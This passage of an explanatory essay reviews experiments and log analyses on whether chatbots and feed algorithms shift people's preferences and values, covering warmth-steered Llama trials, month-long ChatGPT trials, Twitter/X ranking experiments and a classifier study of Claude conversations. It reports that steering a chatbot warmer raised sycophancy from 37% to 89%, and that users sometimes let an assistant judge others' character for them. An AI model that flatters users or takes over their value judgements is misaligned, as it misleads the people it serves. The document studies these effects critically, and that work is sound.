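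The comparison shows the effect of talking with a chatbot instead of reading text from one. If reading AI-written text also changes people's priorities, the comparison misses that change. The chat groups also spent longer on the second round (12.4 to 13.7 minutes, against 9.1), and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time. A group that spent the same time thinking alone, or talking to another person, would have helped.

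Such a shift would be hard to detect from the outside. Participants' ratings of the chatbot didn't predict who shifted. Their advice contained more words from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but the amount of reuse didn't explain the shift either.

People vary in how strongly they favour some values over others. In the third round, but not before, this variation had shrunk in the chat groups relative to the readers, by 39% of its original size. Part of the gap arose because variation among the readers grew. The result needs replication, but a group's average can return to normal while the differences between its members have changed.

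Rahman and colleagues interpret the main result as a temporary change in which of a person's values are active, and they don't claim that anyone's lasting values changed. Even a shift of a few minutes can matter, because someone may make a lasting decision while it is strongest, for example by accepting a job offer straight after discussing it with an assistant.

### Varying how warm the chatbot is

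In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour and followed people for four weeks. They studied the effects of relationship-seeking behaviour, in which the chatbot jokes, expresses simulated emotions, talks about itself and shows that it is invested in the user.

They controlled this with a steering vector. While a language model composes a reply, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, h, that represent the text so far. The researchers trained another list, v, on pairs of warm and distant replies, and then changed one layer of the Llama 3.1 70B model so that it used

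h + λv

in place of h. With λ = 1, the model was at its warmest in the trial, with λ = −1 it was at its most formal, and with λ = 0 it was unchanged. The trial also used the values halfway between these.

A written instruction to be warm or formal would have been simpler, but users can get a model to abandon it. When the researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner, the warmth of models that relied on instructions changed by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models changed by less than 0.25. Participants in a randomised trial who can make a cold chatbot warm by asking have chosen their own treatment.

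Steering the chatbot to be warmer also made it agree with users more. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects of warmth may therefore be effects of agreement.

The month-long trial began with 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned the conversation topic (emotional and personal topics or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares everyone who had a warm version (λ above 0) with everyone who had a cold one (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

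| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Seeing it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI assistants are conscious | +11.0 |

The baseline is a cold chatbot, and people reacted to that too. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% at the other settings. Some of the differences in the table may therefore arise because the cold chatbot put people off.

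### Dose and repetition

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot may have seemed too eager. A trial that compared only the unchanged model with the warmest one would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models for warmth, and the median model released in 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, not far below that peak.

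Repeated conversations affected liking and attachment differently. People found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but 4 points by the twentieth, as they tired of the warm ones and got used to the cold ones. Over the same month, people's sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warm chatbots. Psychologists who study addiction make a similar distinction between liking something and wanting it.

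Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting their chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person joins this group for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who discuss emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one. These estimates are less solid than the averages because the classification used only the direction of each person's trends, so a tiny rise counted the same as a large one. The average increase in sadness came mostly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so an app that stays available might not produce it.

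A month of warm conversation with a chatbot did not measurably improve mental health compared with cold conversation. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

To study the effect of repetition, the researchers gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. In this group, warmth had no significant effect on the wish for AI companionship (+1.3 points) or on the belief that AI really is conscious (+0.9, against +4.9 after a month of conversations). The researchers randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots within each sample, so the warm and cold groups can be compared fairly. But they recruited the two samples separately, so the comparison of a month with a single session isn't randomised. The month group also answered attachment questions every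 Friday and did weekly tasks in which the chatbot discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations. Kirk and colleagues therefore call the comparison between the two samples non-causal.

### One month-long trial in three papers

At least three papers draw on the four-week ChatGPT trial with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trial's conversations alongside data from ordinary users. Study 4 in the 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues, a longitudinal study, has the same participants and design, and they refer readers to Fang and colleagues for the other outcomes. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker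 evidence than agreement among three separate trials would be.

Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some to personal prompts, such as what they were most grateful for, and others to non-personal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference.

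| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Relative to the non-personal group, the personal prompts raised the share choosing AI by 12.8 points (11.6 + 1.2) and lowered the share choosing a human by 8.8. The open-ended group also shifted towards AI, by 10.7 points relative to the same baseline, although an automated classifier counted only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. That group's move away from humans was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's. Humans remained the more popular choice in every group.

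The non-personal group also talked to ChatGPT every day, so the 12.8 points measure the effect of the conversation topic. If a month of daily ChatGPT use on any topic had made people more willing to confide in it, and bad news about AI had made them less willing by the same amount, the non-personal group's results would be as flat as they are. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they note that holidays or the season could explain why loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across all groups.

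### A human stranger as the comparison

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments. Participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

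Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with AI made people more willing to choose it again, but their group sizes suggest that the human chats changed preferences more. Before the chat, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (67.7%) and 258 of the 415 in the human group (62.2%) had chosen AI. Afterwards, the AI group's share had risen by only about 2 points, while the human group's had fallen by about 17. Most of the gap seems to come from people who had expected to prefer an AI and then found talking to a stranger better than they had feared. They rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had expected.

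These before-and-after figures are rough because the question changed slightly between the two dates, from "another participant" to "a human stranger" and from the present experience to a future one. The assignment also wasn't fully random, since the software moved people to the AI group if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes. But even a perfect trial with two groups could show only that AI and human partners lead to preferences 25 points apart, not which partner changed people's minds. A third group who described their experience and then talked to nobody could have settled this.

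### Who left and who talked longer

The month-long ChatGPT trial enrolled 2,539 people, and its analysis included 981 (39%) of them. The researchers excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey and 101 for using the chatbot too little, along with smaller groups. All of these exclusions depend on what people did after joining, which their assigned condition can affect. For example, someone unwilling to confide in a machine might complete a month of questions about history but drop out if assigned questions about her feelings.

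The first-day answers give some reason to worry about this, because 31.6% of the personal group had chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce starting differences this large only about four times in a thousand. Selective dropout could explain the differences, and so could bad luck. The shift remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but that adjustment can't correct for differences those answers don't capture, such as how ready people were to change their minds about chatbots.

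Kirk and colleagues lost far fewer people. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups. Participants could miss one session a week, and those who completed a week earned a bonus.

People also chose how long to talk. In the ChatGPT trial, the average was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Phang and colleagues also found a link between very heavy use and signs of dependence among ordinary ChatGPT users. Neither result shows that longer use caused the harm, because nobody was randomly assigned to talk longer. For example, a participant whose marriage is failing may talk to the chatbot more and become lonelier because of the marriage.

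Adjusting for time doesn't solve this, and it can weaken the comparisons that were randomised. Participants in this trial used text or one of two voices, neutral or expressive. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and expressive-voice users 6.16. Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence with voice than with text when they held time constant. But someone who types for six minutes a day uses the chatbot more than the average text user, while someone who speaks for six minutes is about average for the expressive voice. Holding time constant compares these two people, who may differ in many ways besides the version they used.

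The content of the conversations raises the same problem. People whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI on the last day. Shi and colleagues rightly report this as a prediction, because a user who is already warming to the chatbot will tell it more about her feelings and so receive more validation. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem for warmth by setting its level themselves, but like the others they could not control what participants brought to the conversation.

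Repeated questionnaires can distort trends over time even when every group answers them. Kirk and colleagues asked people every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. The question may have suggested to some people that they ought to be sad, and so contributed to the rise in sadness among people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones.

### Whether a preference for AI says anything about values

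Of these studies, only the half-hour one measured values as psychologists define them. The month-long trials mainly measured well-being and attitudes to AI, such as whether someone would confide in a chatbot, miss it or think it conscious. Someone may become more willing to confide in a chatbot over a month and still care just as much about friendship, honesty and security.

A new preference for AI may also come from learning. After five minutes with an AI, people in the short experiments rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to, whichever partner they had wanted. Someone who has always wanted to feel understood and discovers that a chatbot can make her feel that way has a new belief about the chatbot but the same value as before. In a DR-MDP, as in the grapefruit example, this counts as a changed reward function only if the designer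 includes her beliefs in her cognitive state.

Her values might change later if she acts on the preference. If she talks to ChatGPT in the evenings instead of calling her sister, a year of this might change how much family matters to her. But Shi and colleagues asked people only whom they would choose, and acknowledge that they didn't record whom participants actually turned to. Nobody in these trials measured whether calling family less changed people's values.

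### After the last conversation

The month-long trials took their final measurements on or near the last day of use. They show that some preferences can change during four weeks of conversations, but not whether the changes last afterwards. The few follow-ups after a break from the study's chatbot came after single sessions. Rahman and colleagues waited minutes and found that the shift had mostly gone. Kirk and colleagues waited a month and found no significant effect of warmth on the wish for AI companionship. People who talk to an assistant every day may never have such a break, so fading after one conversation is little reassurance about daily use.

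The trends can't continue unchanged for long after the month, and four weeks of data don't show when they would change. If sadness at the end of each week's conversations kept rising by 1.92 points a week, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. If the warm chatbots' advantage in engagement kept shrinking at its observed rate, it would disappear in the seventh week, and after that people would find the cold ones more engaging. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to later assistants even for the first month.

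A year-long trial would need people willing to go without a chatbot for a year. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, which matched the UK population on age, sex and ethnicity, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. People who would agree to give that up for a year and keep to it are probably unusual in the very preferences the trial would measure.

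## Feed experiments and chat logs from deployed systems

A company that withholds a system from some users from launch does not have to recruit people to go without it. Twitter's home timeline, the feed users see first, used to show posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In 2016, Twitter began using machine learning to choose and order the posts, but it kept a randomly chosen 1% of all accounts on the old timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which by then included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline.

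### Four years without a ranked timeline

Twitter assigned existing accounts to the control group at the start and new accounts when people created them. Nobody in the group had ever had a ranked timeline, so it came closer to showing what happens without the system than any of the month-long chatbot trials. The treatment group was another 4% of accounts. Its members could temporarily switch ranking off, but the researchers still counted them as treated so that people's own choices didn't affect the comparison.

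Huszár and colleagues measured how many people saw a given set of tweets. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification is then

(share of ranked users reached ÷ share of control users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 30 in every 1,000 ranked users and 20 in every 1,000 control users, their amplification would be 50%. Between April and August 2020, amplification in Canada was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Individual politicians' amplification was not significantly associated with their party.

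These figures measure what people saw. The researchers didn't ask anyone what they thought, so the study can't show whether four years of ranking had changed anyone's political preferences. A survey of both groups might have shown this, unless the old timeline had driven more people to leave Twitter than the ranked one had.

### Ranked posts that reach the control group

Members of the control group still followed people with ranked timelines, so their own timelines included retweets of posts the algorithm had shown those people. This spillover breaks an assumption behind the usual analysis of randomised trials, that each person's result depends only on their own treatment. Huszár and colleagues therefore say their experiment can't give an unbiased estimate of the average effect of ranking.

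Suppose 20 in every 1,000 users would see a tweet if nobody had a ranked timeline. With ranking, 40 in every 1,000 treated users see it. Some of them retweet it, which raises the figure for control users from 20 to 25. The measured amplification is 60% (40 ÷ 25 − 1), but compared with a Twitter without ranking it is 100% (40 ÷ 20 − 1). Huszár and colleagues also expect spillover to shrink the differences between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

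Only 1% of accounts were in the control group, so almost everyone its members followed could have a ranked timeline. A larger control group would have reduced this spillover but not removed it. The same problem arises in the version of Nora's year in which all her friends use assistants.

Control users also received personalised recommendations from Twitter. The experiment covered only the home timeline. Search results, trending topics, notifications, emails and suggestions of accounts to follow remained personalised for everyone. If a control user followed a politician because Twitter had suggested the account, that politician's tweets then appeared in her unranked timeline. Huszár and colleagues say it would be wrong to describe this group as receiving no algorithmic recommendations.

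The treatment also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking. The 2020 figures therefore come from a system developed partly through comparisons with the control group.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

By 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

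| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

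Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) when the algorithm was switched on. An equal and opposite effect from switching it off would have lowered the index by about 0.12, but the estimate was a rise of 0.02. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a fall of 0.12 is very unlikely. The switching-off comparison also had about three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect.

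Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may change faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to shift. Values may change just as slowly as those identities, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

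The results seem to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who stayed on their usual one (22.7% against 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues checked whether selective dropout could explain the estimates and concluded that it didn't.

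### Why removal doesn't undo the influence

The accounts people follow help explain why the two switches had different effects. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative political activists. Those who switched away from it didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so posts from accounts they had discovered through the algorithm kept appearing in their chronological feed.

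The researchers compared the chronological feeds that people in the switching-on experiment saw or would have seen. Among the smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people assigned to the algorithm than for those who stayed on the chronological setting. So two people can both use the "unranked" feed and see different posts because one of them used the algorithm earlier.

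An experiment that switches a system off can underestimate its influence, because the system may already have changed the people who lose it. Suppose Nora's assistant has raised her score for free time by 5 points, and researchers take it away for seven weeks. If the effect doesn't fade, she scores the same as she would have with the assistant, and the experiment shows no effect. If the effect fades by 10% a week, after seven weeks she still scores 2.4 points higher than if she had never used the assistant, so the experiment detects only 2.6 of the 5 points.

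Gauthier and colleagues discuss an earlier study that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election and detected no effect on political attitudes. Their own results show why this doesn't rule out an earlier effect of the algorithm. A company that ran only this kind of test on its long-standing users could wrongly conclude that its product doesn't change people.

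The gap might also exist because the two switches involved different people. Participants who started on the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they had chosen to leave the default. The asymmetry remained after weighting the two groups to match on such characteristics. But Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out other differences, such as a stronger wish for control, that might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to an algorithmic one.

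A further experiment could separate the explanations by switching the algorithm on for randomly chosen people, then switching it off for half of them. If that half's opinions stayed where the algorithm had moved them, persistence would be the better explanation. Even then, the experiment would lack a baseline free of the algorithm's influence, because some people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithmic default before and may still have been following accounts they found there.

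Someone who stops using an AI assistant keeps what she gained through it, such as a friend she met at a class it suggested or a job it helped her get, so her later preferences may still reflect its influence. The inaction policy in a DR-MDP avoids this problem in theory, because inaction begins at the first step. With a system already in use, researchers can observe only inaction that begins after people have started using it.

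### New model versions as natural experiments

Researchers outside AI companies can't keep a control group, but they can look for dates when everyone's chatbot changed at once. Such a change can serve as a natural experiment if researchers didn't arrange it and it happened for reasons unrelated to the people being studied. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used the dates when a public chat site switched to newer versions of OpenAI's models.

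They suspected that chatbots and users reinforce each other's views, because companies train new models on what people write, and people then treat the model's answers as independent advice. By "lock-in" they mean a whole population settling on the same beliefs, which is different from a system holding one person to old preferences. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂. People don't realise that the AI's opinion already includes their own, so they count their own evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone ends up with the true value if

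(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and that the group certainly settles on a false one if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 for this to happen.

If such a loop exists, each new version should bring in more of users' recent opinions. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They used a language model to extract the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Most of the analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

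Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The scale is logarithmic, so if every pair in a tree of a million concepts shared a branch of 1,000, diversity would be 0.5.

The researchers then tested whether the trend in diversity changed slope on the day the site switched versions, a method called a regression kink design. If diversity had been falling by 0.001 a week and began falling by 0.003, the estimated effect would be an extra fall of 0.002 a week. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the new version. It allows for users changing on their own. Thousands of people get older, change jobs and make friends at different times, so their own changes should average out to a fairly smooth trend, and a sudden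 change in slope needs another explanation.

On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches with available data. For the third, an update to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one alternative measure suggested a rise. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues don't think that explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

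### What else changed on those dates

Along with the opinions in its training data, a new version's tone, the length of its answers, the subjects it refuses to discuss and the tasks it does well can all change on the same day. If people ask a narrower range of moral questions because the new version refuses more of them, the trend will bend as Qiu and colleagues predict even if there is no feedback loop. Their design could show that switching versions affected what people wrote, but not which feature of the new version was responsible.

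The mix of users may also change. A new version might attract people who want to try it for one purpose, which would shift the average without changing anyone's preferences. To reduce this problem, Qiu and colleagues followed the 1% most engaged users and compared each person's messages before and after the updates, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six versions of this analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short (p = 0.07). The most engaged users may also respond differently from the other 99%.

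An election or the start of a university term close to a version switch could also change many people's messages at once. Qiu and colleagues report that no releases of competing chatbots coincided with these updates, but they accept that the method is vulnerable to other changes over time and call their evidence early-stage. With only three switch dates, a single coincidence could affect the results a good deal.

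Even a clear bend would be evidence only about the difference between one version of ChatGPT and the previous one, not between having a chatbot and having none. It would also be a change in what people type, which can happen while their moral views stay the same. For example, someone may ask fewer kinds of moral question because she has learned which ones a chatbot answers well.

### Distorted value judgements in single conversations

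Anthropic can analyse far more conversations with its assistant, Claude, than outsiders can. For *Who's in Charge?*, its researchers and their colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for potential distortion of users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

For value judgements, the lowest rating means Claude helped the user work out her own values without imposing a judgement. The highest means the user systematically relied on Claude to make her moral judgements. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations received the highest rating. The most common pattern was Claude judging someone's character, and users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least a moderate rating for one of the three kinds of distortion.

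The researchers checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated "mild" and the classifier rated "moderate" counts as a success, even though the boundary between those two levels determines whether the conversation is included in the 8%.

These ratings measure only the potential for distortion, so the researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no signs of distorted value judgements.

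They warn against reading that last result as reassurance. Their method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone who adopted Claude's view that her partner is selfish, and still holds it a year later, would see nothing to regret. The search is therefore best at finding changes that users noticed and rejected, and most likely to miss lasting changes that they accepted.

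Users' ratings are no better as a warning. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs of actually distorted value judgements or actions received a much lower share, which the researchers attribute to the regret users often expressed in them.

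The analysis also treated each conversation separately. If a user accepted a harsh verdict on her brother on Monday, the log of that conversation would look the same whether she forgave him by Thursday or never spoke to him again. In the half-hour chatbot trial, the shift in priorities had mostly faded by the next questionnaire, so what someone says during a conversation is a poor guide to what she will want later.

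The researchers classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Potential distortion became more common over this period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, close to the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they don't use the release dates to estimate an effect. The rise was spread over several months, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations may make up more of the sample. But the increase also occurred within the most affected subjects, so a shift towards personal subjects can't be the whole explanation.

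### When a prompt reflects the last reply

Linking each user's conversations over a year would show changes that aren't visible in single conversations, but not what caused them, because each prompt may partly reflect the replies before it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, draw on research in which people choose media that suit their views, and those media then shape their views and their next choices. A user who keeps returning to a subject may have cared about it all along, been led to it by the assistant, or both.

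A simple comparison of an assistant's replies with users' later prompts can find an effect where there is none. Suppose half of the users lean towards rest and half towards work, and the assistant has learned to agree with them. It recommends rest to 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. Whatever it recommends, 80% of the first half and 20% of the second ask about rest the next day. Among users who were told to rest, 68% then ask about it (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% of those who were told to work. This 36-point difference comes entirely from preferences that the users already had.

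Adjusting for users' earlier prompts may not separate the assistant's influence from users' own change. Prompts reveal users' leanings only imperfectly, and earlier replies may have caused some of those leanings. If researchers treat everything in a user's first month of prompts as the user's own, they count the assistant's influence during that month as part of the user's starting point.

Randomly assigning replies would make what the assistant tells people independent of what they already want. In the example, 50% of both groups would then ask about rest the next day, correctly showing no effect. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such trials, and suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers would need to compare everyone assigned to each kind of reply, not only those who stayed on the subject.

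Researchers would also need to know what users want outside the chat. A language model can estimate someone's values from her messages, but Mitchell and colleagues caution that without proper validation these estimates are only weak, context-dependent approximations. They recommend collecting conversations along with direct measures of how people are doing. For example, Martin could keep mentioning his friends to his companion app as often as before, while his answers to a questionnaire showed that he no longer cared much about seeing them.

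Even a complete set of logs would not reveal some kinds of influence. If an assistant encouraged every user to value rest, no users would have received different replies to serve as a comparison. Everyone's prompts might show more interest in rest, but this might also happen after a popular book on burnout. Randomising the replies would reveal the effect of the advice, but only for users whose preferences earlier advice had not already changed.

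## How likely it is that the assistant changed one particular person

Petra, another invented user, is 31 and puts her career above family when she starts using an assistant in January. She and her partner have been trying for a child since the previous autumn. In June they move to another city, and the following February she gives birth to a daughter. By July, eighteen months after she started, she puts family above career. She has used the assistant almost every day, at first for work and later to talk through the move and her plans for the baby. Petra wants to know whether the assistant changed her, but a good trial could only show how often assistants change people.

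### How much values change without AI

Several long-running surveys asked the same people about their values repeatedly and finished collecting data before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so they are fairly clean evidence of how people change without chatbots. Most report rank-order stability, a correlation that is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the group's ranking on a value and 0 if people's earlier places don't predict their later ones.

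*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) questioned 270 people three times at four-year intervals. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys, one of which followed people connected with the peace movement from an average age of 28 to 46. The two short-interval figures in the table come from earlier studies reviewed in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024).

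| People | Time between measurements | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier short studies | 6 weeks | 0.75 |
| Earlier short studies | 1 to 2 years | 0.56 |
| Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| The same Dutch people | 12 years | 0.44 |
| Young adults aged 20 to 28 | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| 242 Germans from the peace movement | 3½ years | 0.48 to 0.69, depending on the value and period |

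Very few people can have rethought their values within six weeks, so much of the gap between 0.75 and 1 must come from mood, careless answers and vague questions. The questionnaire also affects how stable people look. The young adults look more stable than the Dutch panel even though their surveys were further apart, and one likely reason is that the Dutch questionnaire measures some values with only one or two items.

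These correlations allow a rough estimate of how often people reverse a ranking, as Petra did. Suppose that two values matter equally on average, the gap between them follows a bell curve across people, and this gap is as stable as a single value. The share of people whose order flips is then arccos(r) / π, where r is the correlation, which gives 23% after six weeks and 31% after one to two years. Most of the flips after six weeks would be noise, especially among people who had rated the two values almost equally. So before asking what changed Petra, a researcher should check that she put career clearly ahead in January and that she still puts family first when asked again a few weeks later.

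The average change over time is much smaller than this individual variation. Among the German activists, the importance of conservation values (such as social order and tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 over 18 years on a scale from 0 to 8. At that rate it would rise by 0.04 in 18 months, while the standard deviation between people was 1.29. But Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute over 40% of the variation in their data to changes within individuals, and steady trends explained only 3 to 6% of it. Most people's scores went up and down without moving far in one direction.

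Petra's age makes change more likely. Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's ordering of nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61 overall but 0.48 for Millennials, the youngest group. A quarter of Millennials were below 0.29 and a quarter above 0.76, so some had almost a new order of priorities while others had hardly changed theirs. The study included only people who took part in every wave, who may be unusual. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu also found more change at younger ages among 10,860 participants from the same Dutch panel, many of whom missed waves. In New Zealand, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable, except for conservation values among women.

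### What a birth does to the ranking

General questionnaires about values don't include a choice between family and career. The closest match to Petra's case is *Attitudes to work and parenthood*, which used a survey in which young Swedish adults answered questions three times. It reports that starting a family strengthened attitudes to parenthood and weakened attitudes to work, and that having a child seemed to matter more than moving in with a partner or marrying. Petra changed in the same direction.

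Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Ellwood (2021), in *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals*, describes a study that found life goals fairly stable even when people became parents. Women who later had children already cared less about status than women who didn't, so simply comparing mothers with childless women would overstate the effect of a birth. The two studies may differ because one asked about attitudes, which change more easily, and the other about major life goals. Smith (2023), in *Exploring the roles of human values and self‐discrepancies in postnatal depression*, cites research in which mothers came to value conservation more after a birth and fathers did not.

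None of these studies reports how many women reverse their ranking of family and career within eighteen months, and no trial has compared that figure between assistant users and non-users. The percentages in the rest of this section are therefore invented.

### Between one third and one

Suppose a trial randomly gives some people an assistant, and that after eighteen months 30% of users and 20% of non-users have come to put family first. Petra is one of the 30%. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who used the assistant and changed would not have changed without it:

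PN = P(no change without the assistant | used it and changed)

The probability that the assistant caused a particular user's change may be higher than 10 in 30. That figure assumes that 20 of every 30 changed users would have changed anyway, but the number would be lower if the assistant also stopped some people from changing. For example, it might help a new mother find a nursery and negotiate shorter hours, so that she keeps her career first when she would otherwise have given it up. Three populations of 100 people, all producing exactly the same trial results, show the difference this makes.

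| Would change either way | Change only with the assistant | Change only without it | Never change | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10/30 = 1/3 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 20/30 = 2/3 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30/30 = 1 |

In every row, 30 people change with the assistant (the first two columns added together) and 20 change without it (the first and third). In the last row, the assistant caused the change in every user who changed. A larger trial wouldn't help determine which row is correct, since it would only measure the 30% and the 20% more precisely.

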